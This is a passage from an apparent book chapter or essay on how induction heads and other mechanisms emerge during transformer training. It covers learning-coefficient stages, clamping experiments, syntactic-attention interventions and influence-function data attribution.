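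The toy network that Chen and colleagues studied has the same trade-off. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 and raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5. The LLC rises by 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three weights that the pentagon leaves free.

This gives a reason for the change, in the sense that the better fit now outweighs the added complexity. A change log entry could record how much the new solution improved the fit, how much complexity it added, and how much evidence it took for the improvement to outweigh the complexity. The comparison is a fact about how many settings of the weights achieve each level of fit to the data, not a judgment anyone makes during training. The formula contains only the losses and LLCs of whole solutions, so the entry would be the same whether solution B contained an induction head or something else.

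### Five stages in a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to a language model. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who both worked on the paper, had proposed developmental interpretability with two others the year before. The model had about three million weights and was a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers, the kind in which Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads.

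They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, which took around 200 hours on one graphics processor. They drew a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, reasoning that a plateau marks a brief pause near one solution. They looked for changes in what the model did and how its heads worked only after drawing these boundaries.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
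|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

By the end of the first stage, the model's loss was within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible when predicting from the current token alone. The model was not yet using word order in any other way, since the loss hardly changed when Hoogland and colleagues deleted the information about each token's position. In the second stage, the same deletion began to raise the loss, and the model got much better at completing common three- and four-token sequences.

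The induction circuit formed over the third and fourth stages. Two heads in the first layer attended more and more to the preceding token, and then two heads in the second layer started matching prefixes. In-context learning improved as they did. But K-composition had already begun to link these heads in the second stage. The model's outputs and the heads' attention patterns did not yet show any sign of an induction circuit, so a log that relied on prefix matching would not record this early change.

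The LLC has a practical advantage over the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking, because researchers can compute it before they know what mechanism they are looking for. They can use it to detect that something changed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, but they then have to find out what changed. In the fifth stage, Hoogland and colleagues found nothing they could interpret.

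The boundaries between stages depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, how much the researchers smooth the curve, whether they measure its slope against training steps or their logarithm, and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. Once they have made those choices, software can find the stages without further judgement. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training four more times with different random starting weights and data order. The first four stages appeared in all five runs, but the last stage split further in three.

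Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs of numbers related by a hidden rule, and the model had to predict the next answer. It first learned to ignore the examples and guess the average answer, zero. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to work out the rule from the examples, and the LLC rose. The LLC then fell for most of the remaining training, up to step 320,000. During this period the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, also went to zero. They conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, because the output no longer depended on many of the weights.

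The falling stages don't fit easily into the standard explanation, in which the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC, as in the example of A and B. A drop in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) analyses grokking as this sort of competition between solutions with similar training loss. Hoogland and colleagues still regard a full theoretical account of the falling stages as an open problem. For the language model's third stage, they have no candidate explanation comparable to the normalisation weights and suggest only that interactions between heads might be involved.

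### Following single heads

An LLC for the whole model can't show which part of it changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the measure to individual attention heads in the same type of language model. They froze all the weights outside one head, jiggled that head's weights, and measured how much the loss rose. They could also measure the rise on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to see what the head was useful for.

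The curves of the different heads looked alike early in training, then separated. Wang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the heads by the shape of their curves, and the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had established separately. In the second layer, the induction heads and a head that matches brackets ended with low values, while heads that had memorised many particular word combinations ended with high ones. A measure of complexity should show this difference, because the rule of copying whatever followed last time is shorter than a list of phrases.

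On the refined measure, the two induction heads finished with nearly the same value for ordinary text, but one scored clearly higher for code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that the higher-scoring head had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by disabling each head and checking which of the model's predictions suffered most. The predictions most affected by disabling the higher-scoring head involved more punctuation and special characters. So the refined measure can point to differences that the prefix-matching score would not reveal, because that score uses random tokens.

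Wang and colleagues also found a circuit that nobody had described. They used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simple word combinations that such a model can learn. From about the third stage, the first-layer heads that had memorised combinations carried relatively less information about this text. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were switching from simple combinations to supporting second-layer heads that handled more complex ones. Further experiments supported this for nested brackets, where a second-layer head came to depend on the first-layer heads at about the predicted time. The shift started around the stage when the whole model's LLC dipped, so it may partly explain the dip, though Wang and colleagues did not show that it was the cause.

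Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so they trust the order of the estimates (this head is more complex than that one) but not the exact values. This matters for the free energy formula, which needs actual values. Chen and colleagues could calculate in advance roughly where the posterior of their toy network would switch, but Hoogland and colleagues made no such calculation for when the induction stage would occur, and they describe the theory's role in their method as an analogy.

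### Does the explanation apply to gradient descent?

The free energy formula applies to Bayesian learning, but people train large networks with gradient descent. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and updates all of them with each new example, so the distance between solutions A and B doesn't matter. Gradient descent has only one setting at a time and changes it in small steps. If every route from A to B passes through settings with high loss, it may stay at A long after B has become the better solution. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why they never saw training go from pentagon to hexagon.

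*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge. The theory's link to gradient descent depends on noise. If training adds the right amount of random noise to gradient descent with weight decay and runs for long enough, the weights it visits are samples from the posterior. Without noise, training can get stuck permanently in a poor local minimum. The theory still agreed with ordinary training in the experiments, but the comparison left out runs that had got stuck.

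Other work supports a looser connection. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) says that the weights gradient descent finds need not be the most probable ones, but still considers the theory a useful guide in practice. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is growing experimental evidence that gradient methods find highly degenerate solutions, and proofs for some special models. Its own mathematics covers noisy descent with small steps on smooth loss functions, and it notes that networks with certain common kinds of neuron would need a separate theory. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) similarly says that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to stages in ordinary training is a conjecture.

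Another problem with measuring the LLC during training is that its definition assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true mid-training. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a forum post that accompanied the work on the five stages, describes a "slight sleight of hand" on this point. The toy network's training does pause near critical points, where the gradient is zero. But the language model's gradient never comes close to zero, so its training does not fit the picture of a path from one critical point to the next. The post's working hypothesis is that the model may be at a critical point for some subset of the data.

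In practice the estimates are stable if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining why is an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the issue by using a related measure, the volume of nearby weights whose predictions stay close to the network's own. This measure works whether or not the network is at a minimum.

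If the estimates are sound, the stages coincide roughly with changes in the model's structure. Despite the word "drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have shown that changes in degeneracy cause these changes in structure, and they list this as future work. The question may even be badly posed, because the LLC is calculated from the weights and the data. When training turns an idle head into an induction head, the LLC can change simply because the head did. In that case the LLC would be a good way to detect the event without being part of its cause. To test whether degeneracy plays a causal role, researchers would have to alter the degeneracy of a solution during training without changing its loss or function, and see whether the next stage came earlier or later.

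A network can change while its LLC curve stays flat. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus. Wang and colleagues found that the two induction heads contributed to in-context learning at different times, which the five-stage division doesn't show. The LLC can therefore be used to find possible entries for a design record, but it can't be used to show that the list is complete.

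Researchers have also applied LLC-based methods to much larger models, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), earlier work at that scale lacked a mechanism identified by other means to check the results against, a standard for how far the sampler may move, and a test of whether the LLC adds anything to the Fisher information, an older measure of how much each weight matters.

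### Explanations from the patterns in the data

Training might also move in stages because of the order in which gradient descent picks up the patterns in the data. The clearest case is the deep linear network. Take the smallest possible one, which multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and suppose the right overall multiplier is $s$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

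$$b\,(s - ab)$$

and $b$ at the rate $a\,(s - ab)$. If both weights start near zero, both rates are tiny, and the loss stays on a plateau. The weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to $s$, until the product $ab$ approaches $s$ and the loss drops.

A larger linear network learns many such patterns, each with its own strength $s$, and a pattern four times as strong leaves the plateau in about a quarter of the time. The loss therefore falls in steps as the network learns the patterns from strongest to weakest. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics because each plateau lies near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions.

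This explanation describes gradient descent directly, without a Bayesian posterior. It also explains what each stage is for, since each step in the loss corresponds to a particular pattern in the data. Its weakness is that it is derived from linear networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports similar progress from simple to complex functions in other networks, but notes that the connection between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not fully established in realistic transformers. The theory also does not easily explain falling LLCs, because linear networks only move to more complex solutions.

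The two explanations may be compatible. Lau and colleagues point out that theorists of saddle-to-saddle dynamics had to invent a new measure of complexity for each type of model, and suggest that the free energy could provide a common one. The language model learned pairs of tokens, then short sequences, then induction. We would expect this order if less complex solutions come first and also if the most prominent patterns do, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

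Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, extended the data-based explanation to transformers with an artificial language. A random grammar with three levels generates the sentences. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, and the bottom level has eight possible symbols, which are the tokens. The transformer sees every token of a sentence except the last and has to predict that one. Because Parley made the grammar, Parley could calculate how well a model can do if it knows only some of the rules.

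During training the loss fell in steps, and the plateaus were close to the calculated values. The first was at about 1.21 nats. At this stage the model uses only the two tokens before the missing one, which aren't enough to determine whether all three form a unit or the first is the end of another unit. Each case allows about two candidates for the last token, so the model spreads its probability over both sets. If the three tokens were known to form a unit, the loss would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, which is where the next plateau was. The lower plateaus correspond to use of the higher levels of the grammar.

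Parley then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the grammar's hidden symbols from the transformer's internal activations. The symbol above the preceding group of three tokens became readable when the loss reached 0.69. This fits the calculation, because a model that recognises the preceding group can infer that the last three tokens form a group of their own. At later stages, symbols that cover earlier parts of the sentence became readable, and the last stage required a symbol that spans the first nine tokens.

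This comes closer to a change request than anything the LLC provides. It identifies the problem (the model could not tell where the last group began), how much it added to the loss (about half a nat) and what removed it. However, a probe shows only that the activations contain a piece of information, not that the transformer uses it, so the link between each hidden symbol and the drop in loss rests on their timing and on the calculation. Parley also leaves open how much data each stage should take, so the account explains the height of the plateaus better than their length.

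Natural language has no known grammar from which to calculate such plateaus. The language model's first stage comes closest, because researchers can count how often each token follows another and calculate the lowest loss achievable from these counts alone. Hoogland and colleagues had no comparable minimum for the stages in which the induction circuit formed.

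## What had to form first

A design record lists the other parts that each part needs in order to work. For the induction head, researchers can identify these from the finished network alone. A training history could add what had to form before the induction head could form. The two lists may differ because the head may have needed something to form that it doesn't need to work, just as an arch needs scaffolding only while it is being built.

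The order of events in training isn't enough to establish that one depended on another. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the heads of the induction circuit began to link up while the model was still learning common short sequences, but the model may not have needed to learn those sequences first.

### Stories about finished networks

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that it is easy to invent plausible stories about a finished network. A researcher finds a neat structure, such as a neuron that responds to only one kind of image, and assumes that the network needs it. Saphra compares this to folk tales about how the leopard got its spots. The network may rely on the structure, but the structure could also be a side effect of training or a leftover from an earlier stage. Or it may have mattered only because something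 else could not develop without it, as complex eyes could evolve only after simple light sensing. These cases can look alike at the end of training, but researchers may be able to tell them apart by looking at earlier checkpoints.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, another essay by Saphra, sorts the evidence for such claims into three kinds. Observational evidence shows that a model has both the structure and the ability it supposedly supports. Correlational evidence shows that models with more of the structure have more of the ability. Causal evidence shows that changing the structure changes the ability. Each kind can come from finished models or from training.

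The essay takes its name from an African bird whose egg markings differ from one mother to the next. Evidence has shown that the markings help the bird tell its own eggs from those the cuckoo finch lays in its nest. Early naturalists had thought they were camouflage. Some of the evidence for recognition is historical, because when birds spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lose the elaborate markings.

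Saphra's main example from AI is syntactic attention, in which certain attention heads focus on specific grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object.

| Evidence | From finished models | From training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Some heads follow grammatical relations | These heads form just before the model improves at grammar |
| Correlational | No clear link across 25 models | None reported |
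| Causal | Removing these heads does more damage than removing others | Suppressing them in training leaves grammar poor |

Causal evidence from finished models can overstate or understate a head's importance. Removing a head that the network no longer uses may still do damage, because other parts have become entangled with it. Removing a head that training needed to reach the final solution may do no damage.

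Saphra concedes that researchers can establish some claims from the finished model alone, such as that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She also says that causal claims require interventions, so watching a network train is not enough. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adds that training histories are hard to obtain, because companies rarely give outsiders intermediate checkpoints of large models, and access to more than one training run is even rarer.

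### Clamping part of a circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on the induction circuit while it was forming. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained two images, each followed by its label, and then one of the two images again, which the model had to label. Because the labels changed at random from one input to the next, the model could not memorise them and had to look up the answer in the input.

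An induction circuit can do this, because the answer is the label that followed the same image earlier in the input. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the input, which gives 50% accuracy. The loss then plateaued for a while before dropping suddenly, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

To find out which parts had to come together for this drop, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Suppose the input is image A, label 0, image B, label 1, image A, so that the right answer is 0. A perfect induction head would put all its attention on label 0. To clamp the matching operation, they replaced the head's attention pattern with this perfect one for every input, from the first step of training, while the rest of the network ran as usual. They computed the loss and gradient with the replacement in place, so gradient descent trained only what was still missing. The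 resulting loss curve shows how the missing part develops when everything it relies on already works.

A small calculation shows why this is informative. Suppose a model's output is the product of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the right answer is 1. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. It rises to about 0.1 if we hold $c$ at 1, and to 0.9 if we hold both $b$ and $c$ at 1. With both held, $a$ approaches its final value smoothly, without a plateau. When two or more numbers still have to be learned, each grows slowly because the others are small, as in the deep linear network with two weights. A plateau that remains after clamping therefore suggests that the missing part has at least two pieces that depend on each other.

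Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of a circuit with a single second-layer head:

| Clamped | Still to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer operation | Matching in the second layer, copying the label | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
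| Copying the label | First-layer operation, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer operation and matching | Copying the label | Smoothly |
| First-layer operation and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

They concluded that three subcircuits have to form. One attends to the previous token and passes on information about it, one matches queries to keys in the induction head, and one copies the label to the output. Each develops fairly smoothly when the other two are in place, and the sudden drop comes from their interaction. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

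This also explained why some datasets delay the induction head. Adding more classes of character made matching slower to learn but not copying, and adding more possible labels made copying much slower to learn without slowing matching. In an ordinary training run, both changes delay the drop in loss, so the loss curve alone would not show which subcircuit caused the delay.

Clamping part of a circuit during training differs from applying a progress measure to checkpoints, which Nanda and colleagues did for grokking. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each a perfect attention pattern for the induction head, and measured the loss. Copying seemed to develop suddenly by this measure, but it develops smoothly when the rest of the circuit is clamped. In the ordinary run, copying developed while matching was still imperfect, and perfecting the matching afterwards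 cannot undo the effect that had on training.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations instead of inserting finished weights from another network. Inserting weights worked much less well if the other network had started from different random weights, because the two networks store the same information in different directions of the residual stream.

In these models, the three subcircuits develop together and none is much use without the others, so the method doesn't produce a list in which one part is finished before the next begins. In the small language model, however, previous-token heads formed a stage before induction heads. Previous-token heads may have other uses in language, such as joining pieces of words, while in the labelling task they have little use except for induction.

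### Heads that only speed up learning

In the full model, several second-layer heads became induction heads. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy with the others switched off, and the others together could reach about 98% without it. Someone who removed one head at a time from the finished network might conclude that none mattered much.

Singh and colleagues then trained the model from scratch with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Each head learned to solve the task almost perfectly on its own, but more slowly than all eight together. The extra heads therefore explain how quickly the model learned, not its final ability. This is easy to miss in a training history, because all the heads appear around the time the ability does.

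The redundancy also makes the usual table of dependencies harder to interpret. The model had three previous-token heads, and several of them could supply the same induction head. The entry for that induction head and one of the previous-token heads may be "false" even though the induction head needs at least one of the three.

The main results held for five sets of starting weights, but the models were tiny, and a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The task rewarded only looking up labels, whereas a language model learns many things at once.

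In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a case with two competing solutions. Each of 12,800 characters now kept the same label throughout training. The model first looked up labels in the input, then gradually switched to recalling them from memory, though it still chose only among the labels in the input. Both strategies used largely the same second-layer heads.

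When the researchers trained a model on data that only lookup could solve, it got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer of a model that had already switched to recalling labels. Second-layer weights from a model trained only on data for the memory strategy also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. So lookup forms quickly in ordinary training partly because the memory strategy, which eventually replaces it, is developing a component that both can use.

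### Grammar and syntactic attention

Saphra also worked on *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), the main experiment behind her argument about syntactic attention. This is a different group from the one that studied the toy network with polygons. The group trained BERT-type models, which predict hidden tokens in a passage from the words on both sides.

Chen and colleagues measured syntactic attention by picking the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest attention link joined a word to the word it grammatically depends on. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

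Across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, syntactic attention did not clearly correlate with grammatical ability or with the loss. The training history seemed more informative. In three new training runs, syntactic attention rose abruptly at around 20,000 steps, and grammatical ability started to improve sharply soon afterwards.

To test whether the second change depended on the first, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

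$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma$ measures the strongest attention any head gives between the two words in a pair. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the average results were as follows.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
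|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented both its rise and the sharp improvement in grammar, and grammatical ability stayed poor throughout training. When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention instead, both changes came earlier. The improvement in grammar consistently followed the rise in syntactic attention, even when they changed the timing of that rise. This is much stronger evidence that the improvement depends on syntactic attention than seeing the two in the same order in an ordinary run.

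The dependence is partial, though. Guessing would give a BLiMP accuracy of 0.5, so a model with suppressed syntactic attention still learned a good deal of grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of that grammar. Promoting the structure left the final BLiMP score unchanged and made the model's predictions worse. They suggest the structure may only have to reach a threshold. That could also explain the missing correlation, if all 25 finished models had reached it.

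When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, however, syntactic attention rose earlier and further than usual, and the model was slightly better at 100,000 steps. This advantage was no longer significant after longer training. They think the early penalty lets the model learn other useful patterns first, probably ones that use more distant words.

At about 6,000 steps, the suppressed models went through their own transition as they learned this alternative. Removing the penalty during that transition produced the worst models. When the researchers removed it after the transition, syntactic attention never showed its usual sharp rise. So whether a structure can still form depends both on whether its prerequisites are in place and on what the model has learned in the meantime.

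A penalty is also less precise than a clamp because it discourages attention between grammatically linked words in every head, and this attention may carry other useful information. Chen and colleagues accept that grammatical ability might depend on something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than on the exact structure they measured. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) instead examines how many training samples a model needs before syntactic attention heads can emerge.

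### Earlier but not necessary

Syntactic attention formed before grammatical ability during training, and an intervention experiment gave evidence that the ability depended on it. A similar experiment gave evidence that some kinds of in-context learning do not depend on induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sudden transition in which induction heads form must happen before a model can learn tasks that copying cannot solve. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model has to produce "Cairo", which does not occur in the text. They trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repetition. This removed about 32% of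 the tokens from the loss, and most of the training signal for copying.

The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and it did so gradually, compared with 12 heads in the ordinary model. As a control, Şahin and colleagues ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, almost as often as the ordinary model, while the model without the reward for copying did so 13.3% of the time.

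The model with little copying could still do the other tasks. Averaged over 34 of them, its accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some examples in the prompts happened to contain the right answer, which favors a model that copies. With those examples excluded, the model with little copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, and the ability appeared at about the same time in both.

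This shows that this kind of in-context learning doesn't require the abrupt transition, at least at this scale. Some prefix matching remained, so the ability may still depend on it. Şahin and colleagues suspected that previous-token heads were partly responsible for the remaining matching. They took the output of a layer containing such heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads seem to have a weak tendency to match prefixes from the start, which can show once information about previous tokens is available.

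The order in which structures form in undisturbed runs can't show whether later learning would have happened without an earlier structure, but interventions can test this. Preventing the earlier structure from forming tests whether later learning needs it, and supplying it early, as clamping does, tests whether its absence was holding learning back. Both results apply to a particular architecture, dataset and length of training, so a structure might be necessary within 100,000 steps but not within a million.

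### Needed in training but not in use

A structure can also affect later learning without contributing much to the finished network's output. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied how well language models predict the time people take to read each word. The predictions improve early in training, then stop improving or get worse, and the turning point usually coincides with the formation of specialised attention heads. Removing these heads one at a time from trained models had mixed effects, but suppressing their formation during training reduced the later decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition changes what the model goes on to learn, and that the heads aren't mainly responsible for the worse predictions.

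The clearest example comes from image classifiers. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied neurons that respond mostly to one class of image. In the early and middle layers of the trained networks, removing the most selective neurons did less damage than removing neurons at random. But when they strongly penalised selectivity in these layers from the start of training, the networks became less accurate. Starting the penalty after the first pass through the training images made little difference to accuracy.

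Saphra says in the Quanta Magazine interview that image classifiers improve if researchers prevent selective neurons from forming. Some earlier experiments found this, but the effect depends on the strength and timing of the penalty on selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues saw little difference with a mild penalty. When they applied a strong one for only the first few epochs, the networks took more than 20 further epochs to recover. An engineer who wants to shrink the finished network could therefore remove selective neurons with less risk than neurons chosen at random, but one who retrains it should let them form during the first epoch.

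## Which training data produced the mechanism

In ordinary software, a comment citing a requirement's identifier is enough to show where a function came from. Nobody wrote a requirement for an induction head, but training computed every change in its weights from some batch of text. The closest equivalent of the comment is therefore a link from the head to the text that produced it. Aravantinos and Diehl rejected such links in 2018 because they would have involved neurons that nobody could interpret. Researchers can say what an induction head does, so the question for this mechanism is whether they can find the text that produced it.

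Training data attribution is the study of how training examples shape a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* divides its methods into two groups. Verbatim attribution searches the training text for strings that match the model's output, which shows whether the model memorised a passage. The method doesn't help with an induction head, which copies tokens even in sequences that never occurred in training. Gradient-based attribution estimates how much each example affected the weights, so it can find influential examples that share no wording with the output.

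### Influence functions

The direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to retrain the network without it and compare the results. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates that contribution from a single trained network, as the rate at which a chosen property of the network would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

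Take a network with a single weight, at the minimum of its average loss. Suppose that one example has the gradient $g$ there, and that the average loss curves upwards with curvature $h$. If we give the example a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves by $\Delta w$ to the point where the gradients balance again:

$$h\,\Delta w + \epsilon g = 0$$

The weight therefore moves by $-\epsilon g/h$. If the curvature is ten times larger, the weight moves a tenth as far, because moving it raises the loss on the other examples more steeply. To get the effect on a property $f$, we multiply this movement by the rate at which $f$ changes with the weight.

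For a network with many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix $H$, called the Hessian, and the influence of example $z$ on $f$ is

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Usually $f$ is the loss on a test example, so a negative influence means that more weight on $z$ would help.

Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this formula. Their solutions are degenerate, meaning the curvature is zero in some directions, so the formula would divide by zero. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to the curvature. The Hessian is also too large to compute, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

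Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They ask how the average of $f$ over the Bayesian posterior would change, and a standard result from statistical physics gives the answer as a covariance:

$$\text{BIF}(z, f) = -\text{Cov}\big(L(z),\, f\big)$$

Researchers estimate the Bayesian influence function by making small random changes to the weights around a checkpoint, as they do to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC). At each step, they record the loss $L(z)$ on a training example $z$ and the quantity of interest $f$. If $f$ is the loss on another example and the two losses rise and fall together, giving $z$ more weight in training would lower the loss on the other example. For models that meet the classical assumptions, the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is the classical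 formula.

In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the Bayesian version found strong links between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". It also predicted the results of retraining as well as the best classical approximations did. But accurate sampling is hard in neural networks, and Kreer and colleagues have no rigorous way to choose the sampler's settings, which partly define the quantity being measured.

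Influence estimates may be more reliable as a ranking than as exact quantities. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that the approximations in TRAK, another widely used attribution method, can cause large errors but still separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. That separation is enough for an experiment that deletes the most influential examples.

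### From one head to its examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ran this experiment for induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. (The studies of the polygon network and syntactic attention are by different groups, whose first authors are also named Chen.) In the influence function, Chen, Luo and Pan set the property $f$ to a score for one head instead of a test loss, and used only that head's weights in the calculation. For an induction head, the score is how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token it should copy, averaged over random sequences that repeat. A positive influence therefore means that giving an example more weight in training would strengthen the head.

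Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights from scratch, saving checkpoints often while the heads were forming. Calculating influences for the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they calculated them only for text samples used while the head formed. For the smallest model, these were all 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then retrained the models with changed data.

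| Change to the training data | Effect on the induction head |
|---|---|
| Delete the most influential samples (at most about 10%) | Formed later or more weakly |
| Duplicate the most influential samples | Formed faster |
| Delete or duplicate random samples | Almost none |
| Swap influential samples for influential ones from another stretch of training | Did better than with random replacements |
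| Ignore a random 95% of the samples | Its score still rose |

The random controls matter because deleting any data might slow learning a little. The experiment also worked for previous-token heads, which were scored by their attention to the preceding token.

Many of the most influential samples would look like rubbish to a human reader. One is an XML file of colour settings in which long strings of encoded characters recur almost unchanged. Others contain LaTeX formulas, program code, rows from a database, or just "Aczg" over and over. They all contain repetition, which makes sense for a head that predicts repeated tokens.

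Chen and colleagues checked that the structure mattered and not the content by having a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 samples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction head's score at the end of the stretch by about 10 to 16%, depending on model size. The patterns came from the smallest model but worked in all four. In the largest, they worked better than patterns extracted from that model's own influential samples.

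The traces relate more to the mechanism than to a particular head. Samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others, while the same samples had influence scores roughly ten times smaller for most heads of other kinds. In the model with 160 million weights, some heads stopped acting as induction heads after the data changed, and others took over. A record that linked samples to a numbered head could therefore become outdated even though the model still had the mechanism.

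Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning improved when they strengthened the induction heads and got worse when they weakened them. They take this as causal evidence that the two are linked, though they concede that something else might affect both. For example, highly repetitive text could also teach a model to use its context in other ways.

### Why the head formed sooner, or why it formed at all

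The induction head still forms without the training samples that Chen and colleagues found most influential, but it forms later. Models with those samples deleted eventually reached scores similar to those of models with the samples duplicated. The samples therefore do not explain the head in the way that a requirement normally explains a piece of code, since nobody would have had a reason to write the code without the requirement.

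The influential samples were also spread about evenly over the stretch of training, even though the head's score rose suddenly. Chen and colleagues divided the stretch into intervals of 100 steps and found about the same number of influential samples, with about the same scores, in each. In the smallest model, the top tenth of the samples contributed up to half of the total positive influence, but these samples also appeared in the text at a steady rate.

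Chen and colleagues conclude that the model accumulates the effect of many samples until it passes a threshold, and that influential samples help it get there sooner. This fits the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which the parts of the circuit depended on each other, so steady influence from the data could produce a sudden change.

The list of influential samples therefore explains well why the induction head formed when it did, but it poorly explains why the head formed at all. Chen and colleagues call its formation a collective property of the training data. If a record cited the XML file as the head's source, a maintainer might wrongly expect that removing that file and others like it would keep the head from forming in the next model.

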